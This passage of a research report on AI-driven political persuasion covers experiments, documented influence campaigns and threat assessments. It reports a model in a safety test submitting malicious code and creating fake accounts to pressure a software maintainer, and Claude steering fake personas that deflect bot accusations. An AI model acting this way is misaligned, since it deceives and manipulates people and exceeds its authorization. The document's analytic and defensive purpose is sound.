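"Points" also measure different things in different experiments. The open conversation that Velez and colleagues tested moved answers by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. That scale is four steps wide, so the shift equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the results for policies in the table. The same conversation gained 21 points in the imaginary referendum, because a small movement across the middle of the scale can turn an opponent into a supporter. The 21 is a change in votes, so it isn't directly comparable to the 9.4,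 which is a change in average ratings.

### What makes a model persuasive

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions separately, so they could compare the contribution of each.

| What changed | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A later release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
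| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Training and instructions mattered more than size. The researchers predicted that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would be only 3.2 points more persuasive, less than the difference between two releases of GPT-4o. They also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 release of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on private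 machines, where AI companies cannot see how it is used.

Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them produce more factual claims. When told to use evidence, the later release of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so this pattern alone does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

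The 2026 contest with debaters came closer to a direct test. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models' advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI disappeared. Because the limits changed length, speed and claims together, it is unclear which of the three mattered. But across all the conversations, persuasion was more closely linked to the number of claims than to the number of words. A 300-word reply packed with statistics would look odd on social media, but a persona that writes like an ordinary user may still persuade about as well as a trained debater, at little cost.

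Participants could stop after two exchanges, so conversation length was not randomly assigned, and the best evidence on its effect is indirect. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the models that had limits and 6.5 with those that had none, yet the models without limits were 4.2 points more persuasive. The content of each turn therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of turns. Conversations were more persuasive than written messages in the 2025 experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but a difference of about three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

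Personal data helped least. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence in its favour. In the experiment, 900 people debated a randomly chosen topic for about ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. The paper's headline figure of 64.4% comes from converting odds of 1.81 to 1 into a probability. It means that GPT-4 did better in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, not that it persuaded 64.4% of people.

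The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with personal data than without it. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues withdrew that finding in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was 7%, above the usual 5% limit. The experiment can't rule out a benefit from personal data, but it no longer provides good evidence of one.

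This casts doubt on the proposal by PLA writers to use "personalized user portraits" for precision attacks, and on Green's proposal to define cognitive warfare by its use of profiling. However, these experiments tested only whether a profile helps a model choose its arguments. A profile might be more useful for choosing whom to contact, such as undecided voters in a close district.

### From opinions to actions

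An influence campaign may aim to get people to act rather than to change their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. Signing was a real but easy action that required giving a name and email address on a separate website.

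The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Asking the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they could compare only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, so they might have missed a moderate link. They also found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a foreign campaign could have an effect by getting sympathisers to act, even if a survey showed that nobody had changed their mind.

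### More claims, less accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated the models' 466,769 claims using software they had checked against professional fact-checkers, which found 81% of the claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Telling the later release of GPT-4o to use evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

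The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Another form of training made models more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were, so developers may not have to choose between accuracy and persuasiveness.

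In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Lin's team found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

Fact-checking would therefore catch only some persuasive campaigns, because a chatbot can be very persuasive while most of its claims are true.

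### Repeated contact and groups of personas

An influence operation can target the same person many times, but researchers know little about whether the effects add up. In the eight-week experiment, the effect of the hidden arguments did not clearly grow from one weekly survey to the next, but the average person in that group heard only two or three of them. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides a set of conversations in which people discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks, so that researchers can study how trust and opinions develop over time. The slow, "chronic" objectives that Rushing and colleagues describe remain largely untested.

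An operation could also surround one person with several personas that appear to agree, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an experiment in which adding one-sided persuaders alienated participants and reduced the number who changed their minds. It also cites work in which several agents changed more opinions by creating social pressure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites research in which AI personas that shared participants' identities encouraged generous behaviour such as donating. The results may differ because people resist a group that seems to be selling them something but follow one that seems to be made up of their peers.

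In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), researchers placed AI agents in groups of people who were settling on shared conventions. The agents had no special role, but they changed what the groups agreed on and how strongly. The effect did not rise steadily with the proportion of agents, so an analyst can't assume that twice as many fake accounts would have twice the effect. In a preliminary experiment reported in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), networks of people and AI participants ended up less polarised than networks of people alone, but the AI participants were not trying to divide the discussion.

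Some researchers simulate whole networks by using AI models in place of people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested whether models can stand in for people in this way. It recorded how 391 people changed their opinions after reading three messages, then had AI models imitate each person using that person's answers about personality and background. The models predicted the changes poorly. A simulated campaign may show that AI agents can coordinate, but it is weak evidence that real people would believe them.

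### Paid participants and real audiences

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only the second step, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven turns on average. Many seem to have found the discussion interesting, but they had already agreed to take part in a survey. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

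Participants also usually hear only one side. As Vargiu and Nai point out, voters in a real election encounter many competing messages and can ignore any of them. A persuasive chatbot might have less effect if the other side had one too.

The experiments also differ in what participants knew. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas participants in the 2026 contest with debaters did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Salvi's participants correctly identified GPT-4 about three times out of four, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than those who thought they were debating a person. This may only be because people took good arguments as a sign of AI.

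Knowing that a partner is an AI may protect people less than knowing that it has a motive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning before the conversation helped participants who saw it resist persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a model was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. However, the open chatbot in the eight-week experiment had a large effect even though users recognised that it was trying to persuade them. A fake persona may avoid both kinds of suspicion by passing as an ordinary person with an honest opinion.

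### The Reddit experiment

In an experiment that caused a scandal, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. People use this section of Reddit to post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award a delta to someone who has changed or significantly challenged their view.

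The forum's moderators announced in April 2025 that the experiment had been unauthorised. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, lists the main objections as covert automation, invented identities and demographic profiling without informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that it had warned the lead researcher. Reddit's chief lawyer called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment". The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

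The experiment shows that AI comments could compete with human ones in a busy forum for months without being exposed. It is weak evidence about persuasion elsewhere, because the people who awarded deltas had come to the forum to have their opinions challenged. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's view moved or whether the change lasted. Researchers who wanted better evidence from a live forum would need users' consent, but asking for it would alert those users to the personas.

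### Figures for a threat model

An analyst can use these experiments to estimate the effect of a conversation in which a person reads and answers several persuasive messages. For a well-known presidential candidate, 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 is a reasonable range. For a policy on which opinions are less settled, 9 to 14 points fits most of the results. For a worst case, an analyst can use the 2025 estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues that the most persuasive combination of methods would average 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A passing mention in a conversation about something else would have a much smaller effect, probably about one point.

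Each estimate of a campaign's effect needs to specify a date, because the effect fades. A campaign that ends a month before a vote might keep a third or two fifths of its immediate effect, and one that ends ten months before might keep about a seventh. A campaign meant to produce signatures or protests needs a separate estimate, because the methods that change opinions are not necessarily the ones that make people act.

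The largest unknown is how many targets would finish such a conversation with a persona they had not chosen to talk to. None of the controlled experiments let an AI agent choose its own targets, contact them over several days and change its approach after each reply, so no one has measured the effect of a full AI swarm. Most participants were British or American and wrote in English. To apply the results, an analyst in Taiwan or the Baltic states would have to assume that they carry over to other languages and to voters who already expect propaganda from a hostile neighbour.

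## How AI is used in known influence campaigns

In most of the influence campaigns that investigators documented in 2025 and 2026, people chose the targets and ran the accounts, while AI wrote, translated or polished the text. The clearest exception is a commercial service from 2025 in which a model decided when fake accounts should comment, like or share. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ban abusive accounts and then publish reports on what the users were doing. The companies can describe in detail how operators used AI because they can read the prompts, but they know much less about the rest of each campaign.

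### One prompt, six tweets

A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is close to an experiment on how much AI affects a post's reach. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

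All six tweets came from the same prompt, so AI use cannot explain a 2,600-fold difference in views. OpenAI concluded that follower count was the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because the tweets differed in wording, and perhaps in timing, but it suggests that a campaign still has to build an audience, buy one or use someone else's.

The same Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The team would recruit local agents and organise large events, which a language model cannot do on its own. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

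Campaigns that relied on new or obscure accounts got almost no response. OpenAI (2025) described an Iranian network whose accounts posed as Latinos and whose typical tweets had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that did no better. In one, the operators probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as ordinary Americans, had ChatGPT write comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills, and posted them on X beside genuine news stories. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, a step towards letting software run the accounts.

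The operators of the other Chinese campaign asked for cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked this campaign to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The company was therefore investigating attacks on itself and on an industry it depends on. It acknowledged that the debate about data centres is legitimate and found no sign that the operators had shifted opinion. The campaign is not evidence that American complaints about electricity prices are foreign or false.

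### Articles under false names

Some operators reached larger audiences by placing articles in existing publications. In a case OpenAI called "No Bell", a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia produced long articles on African politics. Many appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian academic records, and his photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile. In total, 53 articles carried Godsin's byline. The user passed on edits and detailed feedback in Russian from a manager, so a person was still checking the work.

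A similar campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. ChatGPT users in several countries wrote news items and comments, some of which criticised Rolling Stone's Argentinian edition for its coverage. One user, a contractor in Pakistan, had instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, although regional news outlets published some of the articles. OpenAI did not link this campaign to a state, so it may not belong in the gray zone.

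OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a larger effort of this kind. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Many of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. Nearly 100 appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but nobody has published how many people read the articles.

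NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports, citing NBC News, that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Another persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a section where anyone can publish without review.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians writing that "looked and felt and read authentic", which would have been much harder for them a few years earlier. OpenAI stressed that this campaign and a Russian one in the same report closely resembled complex operations from before AI. Both can be true, because inventing a journalist is an old method that operators who write poor English can now use on English-language editors.

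The International Burke Institute also relied on false credentials, including borrowed scholars and copied articles. OpenAI rated it at the low end of Category 3 on the six-category Breakout Scale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI could ban the ChatGPT accounts but could not close the institute's website, which continued to publish.

### Reports for the boss

The Russian campaign in OpenAI's October report had a wider reach than any other the company had found, but AI played a small part in it. Operators in Russia ran a fake research body, the Social Research Center, that claimed to be a platform on relations between India and Latin America. They hired people in the region who seem to have believed the work was genuine. Most of what the centre published appeared to be these employees' own research. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors,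 and less often to forge leaked documents and draft scripts for fake recordings.

In those reports, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, but Poles remember that his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Polish civilians. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first campaign OpenAI rated Category Five.

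The rating depends partly on the operators' own account. Extra's report shows that a school held an event, but not that a false email caused it. OpenAI found that the same operators took credit for other events they had nothing to do with. Employees reporting to a boss have reason to exaggerate, and the same caution applies to the Social Design Agency's boasts about Doppelgänger. If the operators' account is true, the campaign succeeded because teachers trusted an email and journalists covered a school event, and it could have worked without AI.

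Another set of work reports exposed a much larger Chinese effort. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked the model to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, though the refusal may have delayed it. The reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. Tactics included forging documents, impersonating American officials and filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics.

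### The personas for hire

In Anthropic's 2025 case, the operators gave a model more control. The Hacker News (2025) describes a commercial service that ran 100 personas on Facebook and X. Its operators kept a structured record of each persona's characteristics, past activity and political themes. Claude decided, based on each persona's politics, whether and when the account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. It also wrote the comments in the persona's voice and language, and wrote prompts for image generators. If someone accused an account of being a bot, the account was to answer with humour or sarcasm.

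Anthropic identified at least four campaigns, whose aims included promoting the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and supporting politicians in Kenya. The campaigns were consistent with the work of states, but Anthropic could not establish who had paid for them. The accounts approached tens of thousands of real users, some of whom may never have replied. The operators cared more about keeping accounts active for a long time than about making posts go viral.

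This case belongs at the top of the middle step. Claude chose actions as well as words, apparently without a person approving each one. But it chose the actions from a short list, and people had written the personas and decided what each campaign should support. To reach the highest step, the model would have had to do something like find its own audiences or change its approach after seeing which messages worked.

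Fraudsters have automated similar conversations. In a Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI reported in February 2026, a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted Indonesian men who had clicked on an advertisement. It then sent them to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT continued the conversations, with some messages automated. The scammers' records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. Fraud is easier to automate fully than political persuasion because scammers can see whether a victim pays, while someone trying to change votes may never learn which messages worked.

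Anthropic reported the personas for hire, and OpenAI reported the other campaigns in this table.

| Campaign | What AI did | What people did | Reach found | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rybar posts, 2026 | Wrote and translated posts and comments | Chose subjects, planned campaigns | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets in one batch | Lowest |
| Chinese posts on data centres, 2026 | Wrote comments, made images, supplied code | Chose the message, managed the personas | Little genuine engagement, no sign of wider spread | Lowest |
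| Articles by "Manuel Godsin", 2026 | Wrote articles and posts | Edited drafts, created a false author | Low end of Category Four, through African news sites | Lowest |
| Iranian fake journalists, 2025–2026 | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | Invented authors, chose outlets | Nearly 100 articles, readership unknown | Lowest |
| Russian research centre, 2026 | Wrote internal reports and some forgeries | Hired researchers, deceived schools | Category Five, if the operators' account is true | Lowest |
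| Personas for hire, 2025 | Chose when to comment, like or share, and wrote replies | Built the system, set each campaign's aims | Contact with tens of thousands of users, effect unknown | Top of the middle |

The campaign with the widest reach is among those that used AI least. Six cases are too few to show a general pattern, but they show that an analyst cannot infer a campaign's impact from how automated it is.

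### GoLaxy's claims

In August 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, revealed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company that analyses public opinion. The documents concern a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro. According to the New York Times report archived by the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy claims in the documents that it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government. The researchers described content that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection". A system that did all this without supervision would be at the highest step of the scale.

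The Record describes a method that collects millions of data points from social platforms, builds psychological profiles and uses generative AI to write for each target. *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (The Online Citizen, 2026) describes a system whose first part tracks political events and the mood of major accounts, and whose second part identifies people worth targeting. Users can search its data on Taiwan to find, for example, which politicians lead campaigns against China in a particular town. This commercial product provides the "personalized user portraits" that Chinese military writers have called for.

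The most quoted figure is less impressive in its original context. Krewson writes that GoLaxy claims it can track over 180,000 X accounts in Hong Kong, but according to The Online Citizen's account of the documents, the company filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to find about 3,000 key people. Filtering accounts once requires only a copy of the data, whereas tracking them would require continuing access to the platform. The claim comes from material apparently prepared for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body GoLaxy grew out of, so the company had a reason to make its work sound important.

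The evidence for the profiles is better. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), which carried an essay by the Vanderbilt researchers, reports files on more than 5,000 accounts belonging to Taiwanese people, at least 117 members of the US Congress, and over 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The Record describes screenshots with recognisable names and faces, and identifies the 117 as Republicans. If the documents are genuine, GoLaxy had collected the data. The files alone do not show that anyone used them, and lobbyists keep similar files on members of Congress.

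The evidence of actual campaigns is weaker. The researchers concluded that GoLaxy had been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan but had not yet operated in the United States. Krewson adds that before Taiwan's 2024 election the system recommended messages that would divide voters and weaken the ruling party. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in either place. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) reports that the company also denies being affiliated with any government agency. An institute of the Academy founded the firm in 2010, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. Even if the company is formally independent, it could still work for the state, since it advertises its services to the government.

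In the Doppelgänger case, the FBI matched an invoice from the Social Design Agency to an article on a fake Washington Post site. A match between a GoLaxy file and a real account or post would similarly prove that GoPro had run a campaign. Without one, the documents are not enough to place GoPro on the scale. They are strong evidence of what the company wanted to sell, reasonable evidence of the data it held, and weak evidence that its AI persuaded anyone.

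### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the makers of the fake video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico released it on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began. On the public evidence, the campaign is at the lowest step of the three-step scale, because the scale describes only the operators' own use of AI. It does not count the chatbots that repeated the accusation, which gave it a second audience at no cost to its makers.

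In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports on tests at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. Between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently pushed back on well-known falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Chatbots can draw on years of published corrections about voting machines, but they have no such record for an accusation invented the day before, and they may not notice that the supporting video is fake.

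The Brennan Center's results concern ordinary chatbots, not influence campaigns, and don't show how often voters saw such answers or believed them. But an operator doesn't need sophisticated AI to exploit the weakness. A new claim, a convincing video and some early coverage may be enough.

### A model that invented its own supporters

No state or contractor in these cases is known to have given a model a goal and left it to decide whom to pressure and how. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did something similar during a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model had internet access and lacked its usual cybersecurity safeguards. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute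 says no harm resulted.

No state had ordered the pressure, so this was not a gray zone operation, and it targeted one person rather than a public. It still matters to analysts because the accounts would have looked like the work of a hostile group, and investigators who found them would probably have searched for a sponsor with a motive when there was none. A single test with some safeguards off shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often models do so in ordinary use.

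### What AI companies cannot see

OpenAI learned of China's "cyber special operations" because someone used ChatGPT to edit paperwork for them. The campaigns relied on locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the AI companies seeing how they are used. The operators in OpenAI's June report, however, used ChatGPT to criticise American AI, and the company said it could not tell why they had not used a Chinese model.

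The size of this gap affects any estimate of how automated campaigns are. As an invented example, suppose that AI agents run the accounts in three of 60 campaigns that use commercial models and in 12 of 40 that use open-weight models. The true share is 15%, but AI companies that caught every campaign on their own services would report 5%. Their figure could instead be too high if operators with private models use them only for translation. Nobody has published real numbers.

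Operators also use models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the people behind an operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 to one that Anthropic exposed in 2025, probably the personas-for-hire operation. The user behind Manuel Godsin asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's finding that the Russian operators in Latin America used AI mostly for reports therefore covers only their use of ChatGPT. They may have written much more with a model whose use OpenAI could not see.

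The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, so readers who treat them as a random sample will overestimate how inventive operators are. The report is also weak evidence of what Anthropic's most capable models could do for a propagandist, because the only case involving them was one of illicit copying.

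Careless operators are also more likely to be detected. Linvill said the Russian operators used AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped get them caught. An operator who kept work reports off commercial services might still be active.

Press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. NPR, Antoniuk and Ahmed all describe the Iranian journalists, but they rely on the same OpenAI report, so their agreement confirms little. NBC News's count of Middle East Monitor articles is more useful because reporters could check the bylines themselves. Tisler's September review for the Brennan Center draws on the companies' threat reports, so it can't independently confirm them.

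Social media platforms can detect some fake accounts that AI companies miss, because the accounts have to post somewhere no matter which model writes their text. The German Marshall Fund reports, without vouching for the figure, an allegation by X's head of product that China controls five to ten million accounts on the platform. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how many of those accounts use AI. Platforms can often tell that accounts are working together, but rarely whether a person, ChatGPT or a model on a private server wrote the posts.

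## Whether published threat assessments account for autonomous AI agents

Neither of the two most recent annual threat assessments from US intelligence agencies describes AI agents that run persuasion campaigns themselves. The 2025 edition warned that China's military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate personas. The 2026 edition has a chapter on AI, but it does not mention influence operations. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned about AI systems that act on their own, and European and Chinese officials have warned about AI-driven influence.

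### Five tests

An assessment can mention AI without helping readers judge how dangerous autonomous agents are. It is more useful if it does the following:

1. Name AI as a tool of influence, not just as a weapon, an industry or an aid to hackers.
2. Describe agents that plan and adapt, as opposed to AI that drafts text for people.
3. Estimate scale or cost, such as how many accounts one operator can run.
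4. Consider agents that act without a sponsor.
5. Give indicators, meaning observable signs that the threat is growing.

The US agencies provide estimates and indicators for other threats, even in a public survey of about 30 pages. In the 2026 edition they project that the number of missiles threatening the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they estimate that al-Qaeda has between 15,000 and 28,000 members. They list the factors Beijing will weigh before using force against Taiwan, including its army's readiness and the likelihood of American intervention, which readers can treat as indicators. They also cover attackers whom no organisation directs, and consider lone offenders inspired by foreign groups the most likely source of a terrorist attack inside the United States.

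### The US assessments from 2024 to 2026

The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2024) February threat assessment named AI as a tool of influence several times. It reported that China's influence activity had become more sophisticated and included experiments with generative AI. It said Russian operators "may use" generative AI to reach Western audiences, although a later chapter states that Russia was already making deepfakes and developing the ability to fool experts. That chapter suggests that the most valuable targets are people in war zones and unstable countries, so the difference in wording may only mean that the agencies were less sure of Russia's plans for the West.

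The 2024 edition also warned that people outside Beijing's direct supervision might try to influence the American elections in ways they thought would suit Beijing. Such an effort would be close to a campaign without a sponsor, but the agencies were describing human volunteers.

At the Senate hearing on the 2024 assessment, Brett Holmgren, a senior State Department official, said generative AI would help actors with few resources try to interfere in elections. The same year, Daily Sabah reported a Department of Homeland Security assessment that Russian operators had used generative AI to build websites that looked like real American news outlets.

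The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) was the most specific of the three editions. The office expected Beijing to use covert influence more often as it adopted AI to improve its capabilities and avoid detection. The assessment cited pro-China accounts that in 2024 used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. It also reported that Russia was using "highly-capable deepfakes" in influence operations.

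The 2025 warning that the Chinese military "probably plans" to use language models this way is a judgement about intent and does not establish that it had already done so. The agencies published no evidence for the judgement. They also described the accounts with AI news anchors only as "pro-China", without attributing them to the state. In the warning, they did not specify whether the personas would be AI agents or accounts run by people who use AI to write.

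The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) devoted a chapter of its March 2026 threat assessment to AI. The chapter covers targeting, weapons design, hacking, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, and warns that humans must keep control of the machines. Its warning about "AI autonomy" concerns military and intelligence systems that governments might deploy too soon. The chapter does not discuss a hostile state releasing AI agents on social media.

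The 2026 edition covers influence elsewhere, but without mentioning AI. It lists disinformation among Russia's gray zone tools, alongside cyberattacks and the manipulation of energy markets. The agencies also describe Russian-backed organisations that promote Serb grievances in the Western Balkans, and terrorist groups that use propaganda to inspire attacks. The 2026 edition drops the 2025 edition's separate passages on malign influence by China, Russia and Iran.

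| Test | 2024 (chapters on China, Russia and technology) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool of influence | Yes, Chinese experiments and Russian deepfakes | Yes, fake news, imitated personas and deepfakes | No |
| Agents that plan and adapt | No | No | Not for influence; a general warning about autonomy |
| Scale or cost | No | Only a forecast that Russian influence activity will grow, not specific to AI | No |
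| Agents without a sponsor | No, only human volunteers | No | No |
| Indicators | No | No | No |

The largest change, in the first row, is that the agencies named AI as a tool of influence in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026. The other rows show that even in the most detailed edition, the agencies described AI as something people use to make content, which was a fair description of the campaigns investigators had found by then.

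### Why influence nearly disappeared in 2026

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported the change on the day the assessment came out and suggested a political background. It wrote that over the previous two years the Republican party and the Trump administration had pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end monitoring programmes and closed an important State Department office. Analysts might have left the subject out because they expected a hostile reception. The timing fits, but Defense One cited nobody who said this had happened.

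The new layout could also explain why influence gets less space. The 2026 edition begins with threats inside the United States and then sorts the rest by type and region. It has headings for cyber, space and weapons of mass destruction but none for influence, which makes the subject easier to leave out. However, the layout may itself be a result of the decision to give influence less space.

The agencies may also have judged that influence operations matter less than other threats. In the foreword, they warn against assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. The best study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign found no measurable effect on voters, so that judgement would be defensible. The agencies would still need to explain it, because the assessment mainly covers the following year, and the November midterm elections were less than eight months away.

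Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, found other gaps in the assessment, faulting its treatment of current cyber operations and of Taiwan. The agencies may have been cautious about several sensitive subjects, not only influence operations. Montgomery and Yang also thought the assessment was sharper than the intelligence analysis in that year's national security and defence strategies.

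Finally, the work may exist in classified form. In all three editions, the National Intelligence Council offers policymakers more information in a classified setting. Other American officials remained concerned after March. In August, a Special Operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception threatened future operations and made a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

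The public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The agencies published no assessment of AI-driven influence in the 2026 edition of their main annual report, but they may still have been assessing it. They used information available up to 14 March 2026, so they could not have considered Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in Britain's July safety test or the cases Anthropic published in September.

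### Britain, Europe and other governments

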